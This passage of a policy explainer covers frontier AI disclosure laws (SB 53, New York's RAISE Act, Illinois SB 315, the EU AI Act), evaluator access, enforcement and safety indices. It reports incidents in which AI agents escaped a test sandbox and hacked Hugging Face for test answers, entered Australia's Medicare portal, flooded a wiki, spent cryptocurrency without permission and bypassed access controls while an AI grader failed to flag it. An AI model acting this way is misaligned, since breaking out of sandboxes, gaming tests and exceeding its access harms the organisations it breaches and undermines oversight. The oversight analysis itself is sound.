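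The White House has shown little interest in taking over the work. It prefers to let the industry find ways to police itself, according to Curi, and one official said companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient but strong reasons to exaggerate problems and learn each other's secrets.

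Governments could also pay for private assessors and protect their access by law without running the tests themselves. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. The most useful thing the proposal could include is a rule that someone other than Anthropic settles disputes over redactions and decides whether an evaluator has to leave.

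## What must developers disclose, and can outsiders check it?

METR has inside access to Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, but a disclosure law gives outsiders some information whether or not the company wants to share it. How much this helps depends on what the company must report, who may read it, and whether anyone can check that it is true.

As of December 2026, two such laws for frontier developers, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

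### What the four laws require

The state laws are similar because New York and Illinois largely followed California. Their full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of that, and the EU sets no minimum revenue. The table leaves out the lighter duties of smaller companies.

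| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Public | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same | Summary of training data; under the Code of Practice, some summaries of safety documents |
| Officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from in-house use | Incident reports and similar summaries | Incident reports and similar summaries | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
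| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside assessment | No | No | Yearly audit of compliance | Usually, under the code |

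California requires developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report on each new model and to describe the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must also submit summaries of risks from in-house use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office.

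Californians can't get the incident reports through a records request. Officials share them with the governor and the legislature, and may redact them first, CalMatters (2025) reported. By January 1, 2027, the emergency office must begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries. These might show that California had four incidents in a year, but not whose models caused them.

In the EU, too, most of the information developers disclose goes only to officials. A company that signed the Code of Practice gives the European Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model, but publishes summaries only where they are needed to address systemic risk. The company must also use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show another way that it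 meets the AI Act's requirements.

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of sales, and a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, as it could under the audits Google suggests. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them.

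### Which incidents a company has to report

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

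California's legislators deliberately narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The California State Assembly analysis of the amendments to SB 53 lists a change limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm." This spares companies from reporting every malfunction, but it also leaves out near misses in those categories. Officials would probably hear about a disaster with 50 victims without a report. They are much less likely to hear about a near miss, and knowing about near misses is more useful for preventing disasters.

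The reports can also be very short. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York will ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved in-house use. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to ask for more, such as how the developer detected the problem and whether there were earlier warnings.

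### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED, Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. It had given them a cybersecurity test in an environment without internet access, but they escaped through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

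Arnold and Llerena think California's law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve the task, and limited damage to one company falls far short of a catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a state official, told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. State senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it.

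Other incidents came out more slowly.

| Incident | When it happened | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents filled a German wiki with posts | May | Outside researchers published a report on September 4 |
| An agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | The Australian government revealed it on September 24 |
| A model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet without permission | June 26 | OpenAI disclosed it in mid-October |

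The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Its leadership had known about the episode for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting them internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

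By October 16, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page. Most happened in May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its chain of thought contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The AI model grading the task did not consistently mark the behavior as a problem. Training can make successful break-ins more likely if an automated grader rewards them.

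The public learned far more from these reports than it would have under the state laws alone. If OpenAI had sent California the minimum required report on the same case, the public might have seen only an anonymous entry in a yearly summary. But OpenAI chose what to include and which incidents to call "critical," and it did not name the government website. Readers can't tell from a voluntary list whether it is complete, and outsiders had already found one incident that OpenAI had kept private.

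The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also limited. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, though OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. They could therefore report what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored warnings.

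### Why Australia heard in September

OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, on September 10, 84 days after the model got in. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model did reach non-public files.

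Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government was also responsible for part of the delay. It took another two weeks to tell the public, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

No AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. SB 53 did not cover it on the known facts, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would not have covered it either, even if they had been in force. Ordinary privacy laws mostly require organizations to report breaches of personal data they hold themselves, not intrusions by their software into another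 organization's systems.

The EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches, but it is unclear whether they applied to a research model that entered an Australian system. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to the AI Office, Australia might not have found out, because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the AI Act lets the EU share such information with other countries only under confidentiality agreements. A duty to notify the organization whose system was breached would have been more useful to Services Australia than a report to a regulator abroad.

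In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This requirement would probably cover the Medicare breach, but it might not cover the wiki, where the agents flooded a public site, or the cryptocurrency wallet, whose details the model had found in public.

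The monitoring would matter as much as the wider definition, because a 15-day deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident has no effect if the company misses the incident. OpenAI did not discover the cryptocurrency payment until September, more than two months after it happened.

### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows it. Anthropic's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company protects its models from theft.

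When a law tells a company to follow its own rules, vague wording in those rules makes the law easier to satisfy. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026 shows the problem. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

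In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that it had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's protections for employees who report violations may be its most practical means of verification.

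California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over information that METR and Redwood agreed not to seek. The Federal Trade Commission has also reportedly been investigating OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Nobody seems to have announced a fine under SB 53 yet.

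The Carnegie Endowment's November study of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is more sympathetic. It argues that acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. But the study also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The state still has to make basic choices, such as how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports.

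Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the study, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. All three finished their work on the study before moving, but its support for trusting companies first is worth comparing with Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), which concludes that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance and that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent."

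The first year supports both views. Officials may have learned things from confidential reports that the public doesn't know. But the most important public evidence about runaway agents came from a victim, outside researchers, a foreign government and OpenAI's voluntary reports, none of which depended on SB 53.

### What the two indices measure

Outsiders also grade companies on what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators, including whether they reveal their training data, their computing resources and how people use their models. In what seems to be the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had also changed some of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored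 14.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

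| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

Small differences can change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, which was 0.02 below the boundary. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed.

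A high score for disclosure doesn't mean a company is safe. A developer that publishes an alarming test result is being transparent, but publishing it doesn't make the model less dangerous. The same experts gave Anthropic both a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. IBM may also find openness easier than frontier developers, since its models are less capable and it has fewer secrets worth protecting.

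Grades for safety practices also have limits. In July, the month of the Hugging Face attack, the institute published an index that ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The experts used evidence collected up to June 3, so they could not have considered the attack. They also relied on public documents and companies' own answers, which left out the wiki incident because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it.

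The companies also have objections. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. The transparency index scores companies on whether they disclose several of these details, so a company can lose points for secrecy that it considers responsible. Google DeepMind complained in 2025 that an earlier edition of the safety index left out some of its safety work, which may be true, but outsiders can only credit work that is visible to them.

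Two of the safety index's 37 indicators partly measure a company's relations with the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reject the ban and still test its models carefully. These two indicators probably made little difference to the ranking, but the companies that ignored the survey, including xAI and Mistral, may have lost further points because the experts had less evidence about them.

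### What a redaction might hide

Some secrecy protects the public. Criminals could have used the same flaw as OpenAI's agents if the company had described it before anyone fixed it. Exact test questions, if published, can end up in training data and make the test useless. Details of a training method could help a less careful competitor catch up. SB 53 lets companies remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

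The law also requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers can then judge whether the stated reason justifies the redaction. Suppose a company reports that a model failed "[redacted] of 12 sabotage tests" and cites cybersecurity as the reason for the redaction. The content of the tests might help an attacker, but the number of failures would not, so the company should be able to publish it.

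Security reasons for a redaction also tend to be temporary. OpenAI may have had to withhold the government website's name while the site's access controls were weak. Once the site's owner has fixed them, OpenAI could publish the name, or at least confirm that it has told the owner. If a company cites security for a redaction and never revisits it, readers have more reason to suspect that the company is trying to avoid embarrassment.

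Readers can also check whether the conclusion still follows without the missing text. If a company argues that its model is safe because monitors would catch it misbehaving, but redacts the results of the monitoring tests, readers have only the company's word that the monitors work. An assessor who has seen those results can say whether the conclusion depends on them, as METR did in November. Without such an assessor, readers can tell little from the length of a redaction, because a single number can matter more to the conclusion than ten pages of other text.
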